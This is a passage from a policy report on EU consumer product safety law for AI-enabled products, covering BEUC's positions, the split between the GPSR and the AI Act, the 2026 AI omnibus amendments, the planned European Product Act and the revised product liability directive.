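BEUC continued to campaign about online marketplaces after the GPSR became law. In a December 2024 press release, *Landmark EU law to make products safer as of this Friday*, it called for "decisive action" against the growing number of illegal products on these sites. Stephen Russell, ANEC's director-general, welcomed the new safety criteria, including those on cybersecurity.

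BEUC shifted its attention on AI to the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In 2026, BEUC opposed a change to the Act that would have left more AI products to the general safety rules.

### How the GPSR and the AI Act divide the work

The AI Act grades AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists. They include harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the bans apply to toy makers like anyone else. Below the bans come high-risk systems, which have the heaviest duties. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it meets two conditions:

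- The AI is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and the product falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product.

Annex I includes the laws on toys, radio equipment and medical devices but not the GPSR, so AI in furniture cannot become high-risk this way. Annex III separately lists particular uses of AI, such as recognising people's emotions.

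The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must be accurate, robust and secure. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

These duties do not apply to AI products that are not high-risk. According to Recital 166 of the AI Act, the GPSR is the safety net for those products.

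The general safety requirement requires a company's products to be safe but leaves the method almost entirely open. A company does not have to examine its training data, keep logs or let a person override the system, and the criterion on learning functions is no more specific. The GPSR also covers only health and safety, so an AI system that discriminates against some users does not breach it unless somebody could get hurt.

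The difference is clearest for products that learn after sale. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance so that the first assessment covers them. These rules come closer to BEUC and ANEC's idea of continued conformity than anything in the GPSR, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

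The GPSR does have two advantages. It already applies, while the high-risk duties for products are more than a year away. Authorities can also act against a dangerous product without first proving that it contains a particular kind of AI.

### The AI omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law that would amend the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026. According to BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), a press release from the same day, Parliament wanted to stop treating a wide range of consumer AI systems as high-risk, which would remove them from the Act's direct scope.

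BEUC warned that children's toys, smartwatches and medical devices could lose essential safeguards, because the product laws for those sectors do not address risks specific to AI. It also expected more fragmentation, presumably because each sector would need its own AI rules. It welcomed two other parts of Parliament's position, a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes and the decision to keep registration of high-risk systems.

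Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, complained that the EU was taking this risk "just months after the AI Act was agreed". He was exaggerating, since the Act had been in force for almost 20 months.

The recitals of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the official reasons for changing the AI Act. Technical standards and the national bodies that would assess AI systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Some product laws might protect people just as well as the AI Act, in which case companies would be doing the same work twice. The recitals add that AI can make machines more efficient and that the machinery rules might overlap with the AI Act.

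The delays justified postponing the duties, but not permanently removing a product group from the Act. The overlap argument is better, provided the sector law actually addresses AI. The recitals partly support BEUC on this point. They describe bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as AI-specific risks, and state that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it.

The negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the Annex I products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and Council adopted the law on 8 July 2026. Machinery was the only product group to lose the Act's direct high-risk duties.

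| Product group | High-risk duties after the omnibus |
|---|---|
| Toys | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Smartwatches and other radio equipment | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Lifts, watercraft and the other groups in Section A of Annex I | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as robot lawnmowers | No longer apply directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
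| Cars, aircraft and the other groups in Section B of Annex I | Did not apply directly before; sector laws are to include similar requirements |
| Furniture and other non-harmonised products | Never applied through Annex I; the GPSR covers safety |

All three groups that BEUC had named therefore stayed in. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where a sector law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and which of the Act's duties can be limited as a result. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The published law provides for delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, although a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* refers to "implementing acts".

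BEUC had also objected to delays, but the duties for AI in products, which were due to apply from August 2027, now start in August 2028. A high-risk model on sale before then can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. So a company could launch a product in July 2028 and sell identical units for years.

The omnibus also clarified what a "safety component" is, which may matter more for AI toys than the dispute over Annex I. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Functions that serve only convenience or user assistance do not count. A talking toy's chatbot is meant to entertain, so it would not have a safety function. The definition still includes components whose failure would endanger someone, so the chatbot could still qualify on that basis.

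The fitness coach from the earlier example raises the same problem. The company could call its exercise recommendations user assistance, and an authority could reply that a malfunction had already torn somebody's ligament. Even if the authority won that argument, the coach would be high-risk only if radio equipment law required a third-party assessment, and makers of wireless devices can often assess their own products. BEUC's press release does not discuss these conditions or give an example of a toy or watch that met them. Many of the products BEUC was worried about may never have been high-risk, in which case the GPSR was already their safety net.

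### BEUC's checklist for the European Product Act

BEUC's next chance to ask for changes to general product law was the European Product Act, a planned overhaul of the rules that EU product laws share. According to *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026), the plan covers reviews of technical standards, market surveillance and the New Legislative Framework, a set of model provisions from 2008 that lawmakers copy into individual product laws.

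In June 2026 BEUC published a two-page checklist, BEUC's *Towards the European Product Act*, with six requests:

- **Responsibility:** Every product should have a responsible person in the EU. The market surveillance regulation requires one for only 20 of 71 categories of harmonised products, while the GPSR already requires one for all non-harmonised products.
- **Marketplaces:** Online marketplaces should become economic operators, and be liable when nobody else in the EU can be found or takes sufficient action.
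- **Repair and digital records:** The law should define businesses such as refurbishers and repairers. Important safety information should stay on the product itself, even when a digital product passport holds the rest.
- **EU enforcement:** The EU should be able to inspect products, ask for corrective action and impose penalties in some cross-border cases.
- **National enforcement:** Authorities need more checks and should pool their resources.
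- **Consumer groups:** Organisations that find dangerous products in their own tests should be able to send alerts to the authorities.

None of the six concerns AI, software updates or products that learn. The figures in Ashton's briefing help explain the emphasis on marketplaces. About 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2025, four times as many as in 2022. When authorities checked toys and small electronic devices from four large marketplaces in spring 2025, 84% of the products they tested in laboratories were dangerous. In July 2026 BEUC and 87 other organisations repeated the demand for marketplace liability in a letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026).

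Not everyone agrees that marketplaces need new duties. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, concluded in April 2026 that the problems with market surveillance lie in enforcement, not in the rules. BEUC's first two requests address this point, since an authority cannot enforce the rules if it has nobody in the EU to enforce them against. An EU-level authority has wider support. Orgalim and the business federation BusinessEurope also back the idea, as long as the authority does not take over the work of national inspectors.

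In May 2026 Finland, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden asked for something close to BEUC's old demand on products that change. Their paper, *The European Product Act as cornerstone of the Single Market* (Council of the European Union, 2026), calls for the Act to deal with modifications made after a product goes on the market, including products with software, and to set clear rules on which parts need a new assessment. The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the New Legislative Framework had found a related weakness, that the framework concentrates on the moment a product first goes on the market. The Commission was concerned with repair and recycling, but BEUC and ANEC had made the same criticism about software two years earlier. BEUC's checklist includes the point about repair but doesn't mention software.

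The five governments also want the Act to be the leading framework for all products, including those under the GPSR, and to absorb the parts of the GPSR that apply across product types. That could change which law contains the rules on digital modifications and which products those rules apply to. However, the GPSR is not among the three laws or frameworks the Commission said it would review.

The Commission had a draft of the Act by September 2026. It would make marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, adds that customs would get new digital tools and gives 6 October as the planned release date. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to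 that date. BEUC's web page for the checklist still called the Act "upcoming" in late November, but BEUC may not have updated the page. Neither article mentions AI or changes to the GPSR in describing the draft.

### Compensation when software causes harm

The EU has also revised its product liability rules, which determine who pays for the injuries that product safety law is meant to prevent. The new rules, in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

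BEUC had asked for software to count as a product under these rules, and for the burden of proof to move from the injured consumer to the producer. It got the first request in full. The directive's definition of a product includes software, and according to a recital, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A subscription chatbot is therefore a product for compensation purposes, though its status under the GPSR is uncertain.

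BEUC got a compromise on the burden of proof. Injured people must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once they show that it is likely.

The directive also makes a manufacturer liable if, after sale, an update within its control makes the product defective, or the product becomes unsafe because the manufacturer did not supply a necessary update. Courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. The owner of the fitness coach would therefore not have to argue about whether the company had finished supplying the product before it sent the update.

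The directive gives companies a financial reason to supply updates, which could prevent some injuries, but it does not itself require anyone to supply them. Authorities also cannot use it to order a fix before someone is hurt.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities reported 4,671 alerts about dangerous products through the EU's Safety Gate system in 2025, 13% more than in 2024. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of them and toys for 16%. Ashton's briefing groups the alerts by product type and origin, so its figures do not show how many, if any, involved an AI function. An alert about a talking toy that gave a child dangerous advice would presumably count as a toy alert.

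The EU's large coordinated checks under the GPSR have been about paperwork. In 2026 authorities examined nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). They looked for details such as the name and contact information of a responsible person in the EU. These details help an authority find the company behind a dangerous baby monitor, but they do not show whether the monitor's software misses a child's cries.

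The AI omnibus gives one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, better tools for that kind of problem. The Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain how they work, and it can appoint outside experts. This partly provides the algorithm testing BEUC wanted in 2020. However, the Office's powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The Office can use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so if it found that a chatbot gave dangerous health advice, a national authority would have to gather its own evidence for a case under the GPSR.
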